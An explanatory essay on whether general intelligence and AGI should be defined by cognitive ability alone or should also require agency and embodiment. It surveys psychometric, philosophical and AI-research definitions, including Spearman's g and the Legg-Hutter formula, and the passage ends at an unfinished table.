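# Should general intelligence be defined as cognitive ability alone, or as including agency and embodiment?

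## What the disagreement is about

General intelligence is something ordinary adults have and a pocket calculator lacks. An artificial system that had it at about the human level would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have never agreed on what general intelligence is. Some define it as breadth and depth of thinking ability. Others also require a system to pursue goals, act on its own initiative or have a body.

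A hypothetical computer system answers any question as well as the best expert in the field. It can interpret a contract or diagnose a rash from a photograph. But it does nothing between questions, and it has no body. Two people could accept this description and still disagree about whether the system is generally intelligent.

The framework that Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* would probably favour a machine that only answers questions. It divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would score a system on each against a sample of adults. It separates what a system tends to do from what it can do, so being idle between questions would not lower the machine's score. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, would reject such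 a machine because they define AGI as "an autonomous machine" and argue that it cannot emerge without a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, require neither a body nor the ability to create new goals, which they consider a human trait rather than a mark of intelligence as such. But they do require a system to interact with its surroundings and learn from the results, which a machine that only answers questions may not do.

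Part of the public argument about AGI concerns other questions, such as how much ability is enough and how a system acquired it. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reported several researchers' views in September 2026, after OpenAI had suggested that AGI might have arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came years ago with the first large language models, programs that learn to predict text, because people could set them an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. Nobody doubts how well the imaginary question-answerer answers, so the remaining dispute is about the definition, not the level of ability.

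### The basic terms

Cognitive ability is a system's capacity to perceive, remember, reason, learn and solve problems when someone asks it to. The question-answerer has only this. A real language model comes close when it runs without a harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and a loop in which to act, because it then answers a question and stops.

Agency means acting on an environment to pursue a goal, whether or not the agent chose that goal. The environment need not be physical. Ma and Narayanan describe an agent as something that continuously senses and interacts through a loop of perception and action. A digital agent's outputs change its later inputs, just as a person's movements change what they see. By this definition, a program that bids in online auctions is an agent. It tracks the other bids, raises its own, and stops at its owner's limit. It has no body, can do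 almost nothing else, and bids only on objects its owner chose.

Self-directed action is agency in which the system itself starts the activity and chooses at least some of its goals. It requires agency but can occur with very little thinking ability. A housefly takes off, feeds and settles without instructions, and it chooses goals if switching from feeding to fleeing counts as choosing one. The fly also has a body, and it is hard to find a clear case of self-directed action without one. The simulated creatures of artificial-life research may come closest, though it is unclear whether they choose goals or only carry out what their programmers wrote.

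The word "autonomous" can refer to either agency or self-directed action. A software agent that works all night on a task from its user is autonomous in the first sense, because nobody supervises it, but not in the second, because it didn't choose the task. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the phrase fits either sense.

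Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world. *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) gives nearly the same definition, a physical body that allows both sensing and motor control. By these definitions, a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot is embodied because it has cameras and an arm, even though a human operator does all the thinking and choosing. Other writers define embodiment more broadly. Ma and Narayanan define it as "spatial presence in the physical world", which would include a parked car. Tan and Jaiswal include sensing and moving in a virtual environment, so a character in a video game might qualify. People who disagree about whether intelligence needs a body may therefore mean different things by "body".

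Definitions based on ability still include some forms of action. Burnell and colleagues include executive functions, such as planning and inhibition, which support goal-directed behaviour. They also include a faculty they call generation, which covers producing speech and text, moving a body and controlling a computer. They don't require the system to use these abilities without being asked.

### Part, cause and use

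The statement that general intelligence "requires" agency or a body can mean several things, and much of the literature runs them together.

A constitutive requirement is part of what general intelligence is. If a body is a constitutive requirement, nothing without a body could be generally intelligent, however well it reasoned. A causal requirement is needed to produce general intelligence but isn't part of it, just as an oven is needed to bake bread but isn't part of the loaf. A practical claim is about the consequences of having a generally intelligent system, for instance that it would be of little use without hands, or of little danger as long as it only answered questions.

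Suppose an engineer believes that a machine can learn what weight and breakage are only by handling things. She trains her software in robots for several years, then copies it to a server with no robot attached. She accepts the causal claim about bodies, but she rejects the constitutive claim because she regards the copy as no less intelligent than the original. She also rejects the practical claim, because the copy is useful as a legal adviser and could do serious harm as a hacker. Her neighbour might agree with her only in rejecting the constitutive claim. He might think that software could become generally intelligent from text alone but would be useless to him until it could repair a roof.

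The same division applies to agency. Ma and Narayanan argue that a system comes to understand cause and effect by acting and observing what changes. This is a causal claim, and someone who accepts it can still hold that a system that learned this way and then only answered questions would remain generally intelligent.

Different evidence bears on each kind of claim. If general intelligence is defined without mentioning bodies, a single machine that met the definition without ever having had a body would refute the causal claim. It would not refute the constitutive claim, because defenders of that claim would reply that the machine was not generally intelligent. That dispute is about the concept, and experiments alone cannot settle it. Practical claims depend on the job, since a body matters a great deal for nursing but hardly at all for tax advice.

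Tan and Jaiswal make a causal claim, that AGI cannot emerge without embodiment, and a practical one, that AGI would be much less useful if it could not carry out a broad range of actions in the real world. Their main conclusion is about proof. They expect that most discerning researchers would stay unconvinced until a system had controlled a robot in uncontrolled surroundings for an extended period. They may be right, but what would convince researchers is a separate question from what general intelligence is.

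*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) moves within a paragraph from a claim about what produces general intelligence to one about what it is. It notes that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and hypothesises that embodiment is necessary to create generally intelligent agents. It then suggests that embodiment may be the key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already show, to the "actual" kind. This second claim implies that a system without a body might do everything right and still lack actual general intelligence. The observation about known examples cannot establish that, because those examples also share features, such as digesting food, that are not part of intelligence.

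Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, avoids this slide by fixing the definition before looking for requirements. He defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given enough time and information, without mentioning what the system consists of. He then counts a property as a requirement only if a system without it would fall short of that definition over some substantial class of domains. He uses this test because humanity is a sample of one, from which alone we cannot tell what any general intelligence must have and what humans merely happen to have. Ma and Narayanan also separate the claims. They concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build, but they maintain that a body is unnecessary.

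How much the choice of definition matters in practice depends partly on how often high ability occurs without self-directed action, which is a factual question. If it never did, definitions based on ability and on self-direction would cover the same systems, and the disagreement would be mainly of philosophical interest.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about how new technologies might set off an arms race. He meant AI systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to gather general knowledge and draw conclusions from it, and "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. Such systems need not be conscious, he wrote,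 or have skills their application doesn't require. Running a mine takes agency but not self-direction, and Gubrud feared an obedient war machine that leaders could order into action "without delay or resistance".

The name spread by another route. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", and that he thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so". Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date it to 2001 and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel liked that the name echoed psychology's g factor, the common factor that psychologists extract statistically from people's scores on many different mental tests.

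The name thus recalled the study of ability, but Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) defined AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", as well as the ability to solve varied complex problems and learn to solve new ones. A reader who wanted only Gubrud's replacement for the human brain could drop the requirement for self-understanding and self-control.

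The editors' opening chapter in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* supports both sides. Pennachin and Goertzel describe their goal as a program that "controls itself autonomously", with thoughts, worries and feelings of its own. They criticize Soar, Allen Newell's well-known program for modelling human problem solving, as a "disembodied problem-solving tool" without real autonomy. A few pages later they define intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments", and hold that a definition should concern what a system does and not how it works inside. That definition does not require worries or feelings, and it doesn't specify who sets the goals. The editors did not ask their contributors to agree on a meaning, only to be clear about which one they were using.

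Most definitions later stopped requiring a body. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the common definitions lost their link with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. On her account, researchers narrowed the definition for convenience, which leaves open whether the narrower definition is better.

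### How to judge a definition

No measurement can show that a definition of general intelligence is true. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same problem in defining "probability". He used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. Because the vague original leaves no clearly right answer, he held that one should ask whether the replacement is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than its rivals. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies Carnap's four standards to intelligence: similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Wang (2019) adopted nearly the same four in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*.

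To meet the similarity requirement, a definition must first fit the clear cases. It must include ordinary adults and exclude the calculator, and it would be hard to defend if it excluded people who are almost completely paralysed. The imaginary question-answerer is not a clear case, because the parties disagree about it, so using it as a counterexample assumes the point at issue. The fit need not be perfect. In Carnap's example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish, which had roughly covered whales and seals, with a narrower one that excluded them, and biology benefited. Someone who wants to deny general intelligence to every system without a body, contrary to how many people now talk, can cite that precedent, but must then explain what science would gain.

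The gain would have to be in measurement or explanation. A definition based on ability is easier to measure, because psychologists have spent a century devising tests of ability and comparing people's scores. Self-directed action is hard to test, because an examiner who tells the system what to do removes the self-direction. Exactness is another problem. Chen points out that a word such as "memory" can mean one thing in people and another in machines, so a definition that relies on it compares unlike things. The word "autonomous" is ambiguous in the same way.

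Carnap also found that "probability" had been used for two separate concepts, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and an event's long-run frequency, and that no broader concept could cover both. The same may be true of "general intelligence".

The disagreement is also about what the definition is for. Brun (2016) distinguishes re-engineering a concept to advance a theory, as Carnap intended, from re-engineering it for other ends. Gubrud was thinking about arms races, so he required only that a machine could take over a general's or an engineer's work. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted to draw researchers away from chess programs and other specialised systems, and they used autonomy to identify what they thought the field had given up on. A hospital looking for a diagnostic adviser has good reason to care about ability and little else, while an inspector deciding whether a system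 may run unattended needs to know what it will do when nobody has asked it to do anything.

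## General intelligence as cognitive ability

People who define general intelligence by ability alone can appeal to the way people already judge one another. People call a gifted student who never starts an essay until the night before lazy, not stupid. A chess player who loses the use of her arms and legs plays as well as ever if someone else moves the pieces. On this view, intelligence is what a person or a system can do with a mental problem, separate from the willingness to take up the problem and the limbs needed to carry out the answer. This definition also leaves room to ask whether generally intelligent systems tend to become self-directed. If self-direction were part of general intelligence, the answer would be yes by definition.

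### One factor behind many tests

Psychologists supplied this view with its measurements. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and that they also tended to be better at telling musical pitches apart. A correlation puts a number on such a tendency, with 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one. Spearman's correlations for six measures were these:

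| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| Loading on g | 0.958 | 0.882 | 0.803 | 0.750 | 0.673 | 0.646 |

All the correlations are positive, even between skills that seem to have little in common, such as telling two notes apart and translating Latin. Spearman proposed that each result depends on a general ability used in every subject, now known as g, and an ability specific to that subject. A subject's loading, in the bottom row, is its correlation with g. If the specific abilities are unrelated to one another, the correlation between any two subjects should equal the product of their loadings. French and music have loadings of 0.882 and 0.646,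 which multiply to 0.57, the figure in the table. The loadings for English and mathematics multiply to 0.60, slightly below the observed 0.64. Because g can't be observed directly, statisticians estimate the loadings by finding those whose products come closest to all fifteen correlations at once.

Spearman's theory grew out of limited evidence. His results for pitch came from thirty-three boys at one school, and he adjusted them heavily. The average correlation between pitch and the four academic subjects was 0.51. Measurement errors weaken a correlation, so he divided this figure by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. For the examinations he used 0.86, which he calculated by comparing papers in the same subject. For the pitch test he used 0.64, an estimate from an earlier experiment. The adjustment raised the correlation to 0.69.

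Later psychologists found positive correlations in nearly every set of mental tests, and g typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on a given test. Psychologists still dispute the cause of these correlations. Godfrey Thomson showed that they could arise without any general ability if each test drew on many small, independent mental processes and any two tests shared some of them. Cyril Burt and others found that some tests correlated more closely with one another than g alone could explain.

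Spearman also considered whether effort might explain the pattern. In one series of tests, zeal had made the biggest difference to how well people told sights and touches apart, but their performance barely correlated with intelligence (0.13 and 0.12). He concluded that zeal could not explain the stronger correlations he had found elsewhere. The inference is weak, because he thought those tests so unsatisfactory that their errors could have hidden a real correlation. But it shows that he treated zeal as something to rule out when measuring intelligence.

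A definition of general intelligence that covers machines cannot rest on g alone. The g factor describes how people differ from one another, so nobody can measure the g of a single machine tested on its own. The correlations between abilities were also found in people, and they may not hold in machines. A pocket calculator, for example, is excellent at arithmetic but cannot remember a face. An ability-based definition for machines therefore has to list the abilities it requires, because a machine that is good at one may be bad at the others.

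### The map of abilities

Psychologists already had such a list in Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, their standard model of mental abilities. According to *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023), John Carroll spent a decade reviewing almost a century of test research. The theory he published in 1993 has three layers, with g at the top. The second layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge they have built up. Each broad ability divides into narrow ones. *Intelligence across humans and machines* lists those under fluid intelligence as induction, sequential reasoning and quantitative reasoning. Raymond Cattell and John Horn had produced a similar model without g, because they did not accept a single general factor. According to *Giftedness*, a review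 of theories of high ability, McGrew combined the two models in 1997.

Researchers are still adding to the middle layer. Carroll listed eight broad abilities, while the version in *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* has seventeen, three of which, including tactile processing, are unconfirmed. The full model also includes psychomotor abilities, such as manual dexterity, and kinesthetic ability, which *Cognitive Abilities and School Achievement* describes as using one's body "for expressive and goal-directed purposes". Intelligence tests usually omit tactile, psychomotor and kinesthetic abilities.

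Supporters of the ability view can't cite CHC theory as proof that bodily skill lies outside intelligence, because the theory includes bodily skill even though test makers leave it out. The theory does not include initiative. Psychologists study drive and ambition under motivation and personality instead. During testing, an examiner hands over every test and tells the candidate when to start, so the candidate never has to decide to begin.

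### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned the CHC map into a test for machines, with McGrew among the authors. They define AGI as an AI at least equal to a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", or in other words in the breadth and depth of its abilities. They chose ten domains, gave each a weight of 10 per cent, and set 100 per cent as the mark of AGI. The equal weights are meant to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights would be reasonable. They applied the test to two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

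| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

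Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, which was tested with ordinary tasks such as naming someone met yesterday or summarising a film seen last weekend. They had absorbed a vast amount during training, but neither could reliably store new experiences afterwards, a condition that Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. A person with full marks in mathematics would very rarely have no memory of yesterday, so a factor derived from human scores is a poor guide to a profile like GPT-5's. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their own total score could mislead in a similar way, because a system could score 90 per cent overall with zero for memory storage and still be severely limited. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile.

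"A Definition of AGI" leaves out motor skill and touch in order to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors" (actuators are the parts that move). Alan Turing drew the same line in 1950, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought it an advantage that this separated physical from intellectual capacities fairly sharply. He saw no reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

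Hendrycks and colleagues do not keep strictly to cognitive ability. They give up to three points for a voice that sounds natural and keeps up a conversation without long delays, and another point for moving a pointer quickly and accurately, for instance by drawing circles with a mouse. How pleasant a voice sounds is a matter of output quality rather than cognitive ability. These points are a small part of the total, but AGI requires all 100 points, so a brilliant system with a flat, mechanical voice would not qualify.

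Agency has an even smaller place. Planning is worth one point, and the sample task is to arrange a fourteen-day trip to three cities around the available flights and a friend's dates. The memory tasks include applying a user's preferences without a reminder, which takes some persistence but no goals of the system's own. Hendrycks and colleagues put an AI that could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence in a separate category, "Self-Sustaining AI", which might arrive before or after AGI. They thus treat self-direction as strategically important but not as part of general intelligence.

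### Comparing a system with a sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind cited this test among earlier efforts that, in their view, missed parts of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. Their own protocol measures ten cognitive faculties in three stages. Evaluators first give the system a wide range of tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. They keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and a third party checks the results. Next, a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education attempts the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms on each faculty. These ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

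Burnell and colleagues interpret some possible profiles but do not set a threshold for AGI. They write that a system below the human median in even one faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". A system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the people sampled, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost any of them.

Most ordinary adults would not score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would. Human abilities are correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be about one in eleven, assuming the usual bell-shaped distribution of scores. This would be an objection to using that profile as the definition of general intelligence, which has to include ordinary adults, but not to using the protocol to measure progress.

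This framework requires more agency than the one-point planning task. Its executive functions include setting and maintaining goals, and its kinds of memory include remembering to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk on reaching the shop. A machine that can act only when someone types to it would fail such a memory task if the cue were a time of day. A machine would also lose marks if it were incapable of setting itself goals. But the framework requires only the capacity for self-directed action, because propensities, or what a system tends to do, do not count toward the score. A machine that could set itself goals but stayed idle would therefore lose no marks.

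That capacity seems hard to test. A language model told to choose a goal can write a plausible one, but it is then following an instruction. To find out whether it can start something by itself, an examiner would have to leave it without instructions and watch, which measures propensity rather than ability. If the model did nothing, the examiner couldn't tell whether it lacked the ability to start or only the propensity. This problem hardly arises with people, because everyone has seen other people start things.

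The framework also takes the body into account by counting motor control towards the faculty of generation. A system with no body would score zero on motor control, and the effect on its profile would depend on how evaluators combined the scores within that faculty. However, Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, and they leave touch and smell out of the detailed list for now.

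Whether a system can act at all may depend on where the examiner draws its boundary. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its harness and built-in tools. They admit that this awkwardly makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter, and call a very long working memory or an external search tool a "contortion" that hides the lack of a proper long-term memory. A model that keeps notes in a file might pass a memory test under the first approach but get little credit under the second. The harness also often supplies the loop that lets a model act, so the choice of boundary affects how much agency an examiner will find.

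### The argument that AGI has already arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and two colleagues use an ability definition to argue that it does. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They require both breadth, meaning abilities across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each domain. They regard any exact threshold as arbitrary and rely instead on clear cases, such as humans, who have enough breadth and depth, and pocket calculators, which do not.

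Chen and colleagues then reject several demands that people make only of machines. In their view, a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, since no person is, and it need not master every field, work the way a human brain does, or surpass humans. With these exclusions, they avoid the difficulty of the ten medians, because they compare a machine with individual people, all of whom have gaps.

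The argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. People infer that a colleague understands from what she says and the problems she solves, without looking inside her head, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines in the same way. They treat no single test as decisive, but evidence accumulates over three levels, which Erika Johnson sets out in an article for the University of California. The first is the Turing-test level, which consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real people. The second is expert level, which includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is superhuman level, which consists of revolutionary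 scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels. They did not require the third, because hardly any human reaches it.

Chen concluded that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too. The argument is persuasive largely because it applies the same standard to both. A critic who raises the standard to exclude machines risks excluding most people as well. But all three levels consist of tasks that someone sets and the machine carries out at a keyboard, so success at them cannot persuade a person who thinks that general intelligence also requires a body or goals. To answer that objection, Chen and colleagues rely on four examples.

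### The alien, the brain, the physicist and the oracle

Chen and colleagues argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it had no body and spoke to us by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. They conclude that motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence, and that critics who require a body have an anthropocentric bias which they apply only to AI.

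Hawking is the only real case, but his example shows less than the others. He could see and hear, his body needed constant care, and he had moved about normally in childhood and youth. He also had goals and pursued them for decades. His life is good evidence that a person can lose nearly all motor skill and keep general intelligence. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' decision to leave motor skill out of their test, but it makes their points for a natural voice look odd, since Hawking's synthesiser would have earned him few of them. His case has no bearing on whether a mind could do without a body altogether, or develop without one.

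The brain in a vat is a stronger test, because it has actually lost the rest of its body. Anyone who agrees that it could still be generally intelligent must give up the claim that having a body at every moment is constitutive of general intelligence. They can keep the causal claim, since a brain "sustained" in a vat presumably developed in a body. A defender of embodiment might also say that a vat would function as a body if it fed the brain convincing sensations and responded to its commands. The example doesn't count against requiring goals, because the brain would presumably still want things.

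The radio alien is a less clear case. Listeners on Earth could recognise its intelligence without seeing a body, but that doesn't show it could be intelligent without having one. Chen and colleagues strengthen the example by stipulating that the alien has no body, though it is then hard to say what we are imagining. The alien also keeps up a conversation across space, which looks like agency. The philosopher Tim Maudlin compared aliens with computers in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He thinks it more reasonable to attribute intelligence to an alien than to a computer, because the alien presumably evolved somewhat as humans did, while a team of engineers built the computer to produce that sort of output.

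Chen and colleagues answer the demand for agency by arguing that intelligence does not require autonomy. They concede that language models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically start work when a user gives them a task. But they argue that the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that answers accurately but only when asked, would still count as intelligent. In their view, people confuse intelligence with autonomy because humans have both, and autonomy matters for moral responsibility instead.

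The oracle is the question-answering machine from the start of the dispute under an older name. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, described a plausible view on which a generally intelligent system must carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Somebody who holds that view will deny that the oracle is generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues claim, without offering a survey, that most people would call such a thing profoundly intelligent. If they are right, the example does show something about how people use the word. Conner also suspected that Chen and colleagues switch between "intelligence" and "general intelligence" in their examples of the alien and the brain in a vat, since people might call either of them intelligent but not generally intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, criticises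 a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

Ordinary employees are a better example for the ability view than the oracle is. A research chemist may get every goal at work from her employer, and her results show as much intelligence as if she had chosen the problems herself. A critic can reply that the chemist, unlike the oracle, could choose her own goals. That reply moves the disagreement from whether a system sets goals to whether it can, which is close to where Burnell and colleagues left it. The people most like the oracle are certain patients who can still think after a brain injury but hardly ever start anything.

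### What "cognitive" includes

Chen and colleagues define AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but Daniel Story, also commenting on Daily Nous, objected that some of those tasks arguably involve moving a body. An alien that lacked motor control might then be intelligent without meeting their definition. Story argued that they can hardly dismiss this as anthropocentric when their own standard refers to humans. The objection depends on whether an activity such as catching a ball or sewing up a wound is a cognitive task. If it is, a system without a body fails part of the definition; otherwise, the definition already excludes such physical skills by counting only cognitive tasks.

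The philosopher Edward Feser makes a related complaint in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He calls the definition circular because people commonly use "cognitive" for whatever requires intelligence. A list of abilities, such as the one CHC theory provides, is one way to avoid this circularity. But somebody has to decide what goes on the list, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they openly dropped the kinesthetic abilities. Their stated reason presupposes a boundary between the mind and its equipment, which supporters of embodiment deny.

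Feser also thinks that Chen and colleagues mistake the products of intelligence for its essence. He argues that skill in mathematics or language follows from intelligence, just as water's being clear and liquid at room temperature follows from its chemical structure. For him, the essence is a set of connected capacities for forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. This too defines intelligence by ability, without mentioning agency or embodiment. Feser rejects the verdict on AI because he thinks computers only simulate this ability.

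### Whether good answers are enough

A definition of general intelligence as ability has to specify whether producing the right answers is the ability or only evidence of it. Maudlin raised an old counterexample, an enormous table that pairs every possible input with a suitable reply. A machine that looked up its answers in the table could pass any typed test, but he thinks nobody would call it intelligent. The table might be larger than the visible universe, but he thinks this doesn't matter because the example only has to show that good output and intelligence are different things. The same objection applies to the oracle, since Chen and colleagues specify only that its answers are accurate. Defenders of the ability view can respond by treating performance as evidence and requiring that the system work the answers out. This adds a condition on how the system thinks, but it doesn't require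 goals or a body.

Feser objects to weighing explanations at all. He argues that because stage magicians produce illusions by ordinary means, nobody needs to consider whether even a very good trick was real magic. He holds that AI likewise uses methods that can only imitate, because programs respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. The comparison works only if no such process could amount to thought, which is the point in dispute. It also fits some achievements badly, because a program that produces a valid proof has produced a real one, whether or not it understood the proof, while a magician only appears to saw a woman in half.

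Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, accepts that AGI is possible in principle but rejects Chen and colleagues' comparison between people and machines, which treats both as black boxes to be judged by their outputs. Vannacci argues that no other explanation of human behaviour rivals intelligence, whereas engineers know that language models work by statistically optimising the next piece of text, which explains their behaviour without any appeal to understanding. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

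That standard would be nearly impossible for any machine to meet, since a machine's mechanism produces everything it does. The same standard would deny that people are intelligent once neuroscience fully explained their behaviour, yet such an explanation would not show that they had never been intelligent. An explanation of how a system works can also explain how it is intelligent. Engineers also know less than the letter implies. Bergen, who co-wrote the original article, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Researchers can know a model's training objective without knowing how it solves a given problem.

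Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, offer evidence that different processes can produce matching outputs. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. This is a good reason to test how a system handles uncertainty as well as whether it reaches the usual answer. Such tests fit easily within the ability view, since knowing the limits of one's knowledge is a cognitive ability, which Burnell and colleagues list under metacognition.

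They also argue that Chen and colleagues have redefined AGI, whose original standards included "autonomous goal-directed behavior". For the older standard, they cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their account of the history is only partly right, because Goertzel and Pennachin required autonomy but Gubrud did not. Gary Marcus, the third author, had also put his name to the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which gives planning one point out of 100.

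## General intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". A mountaineer may reach a summit because of strong legs, good boots and a well-chosen route, but only choosing the route takes intelligence in this sense. McCarthy agreed with supporters of the ability view that muscles and equipment are not part of intelligence. But under his definition, memory and reasoning count as intelligence because they help someone achieve their goals.

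McCarthy also doubted that human intelligence tests could measure the intelligence of machines. Children who can repeat a long string of digits tend to have other mental abilities too, but even a very limited computer can do it. He did not think anyone could yet define intelligence without reference to people, because nobody could say in general which kinds of computation should be called intelligent.

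In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They considered only how well a system performs, regardless of the kind of computation inside it. The wide range of environments makes the intelligence general. They pointed out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

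### The formula

Legg and Hutter turned this sentence into mathematics. An environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent responds with an action, and the environment sends the next observation and reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. They used rewards because many agents don't understand instructions, which is also why people train dogs with treats. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

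The intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment, μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ.

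K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. Σ means adding up the weighted rewards, and the total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's intelligence.

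The environments' weights must be unequal, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. When an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

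A toy example shows how the sum works. Suppose only three environments exist. The first rewards the agent for pressing the left button, the second rewards it for pressing a different button from last time, and the third is chess. One agent is a chess program that treats every environment as chess. The other is a simple learner that records which actions were rewarded after which recent events. The program lengths in this example are far shorter than real ones would be.

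| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Chess program's expected reward | Learner's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
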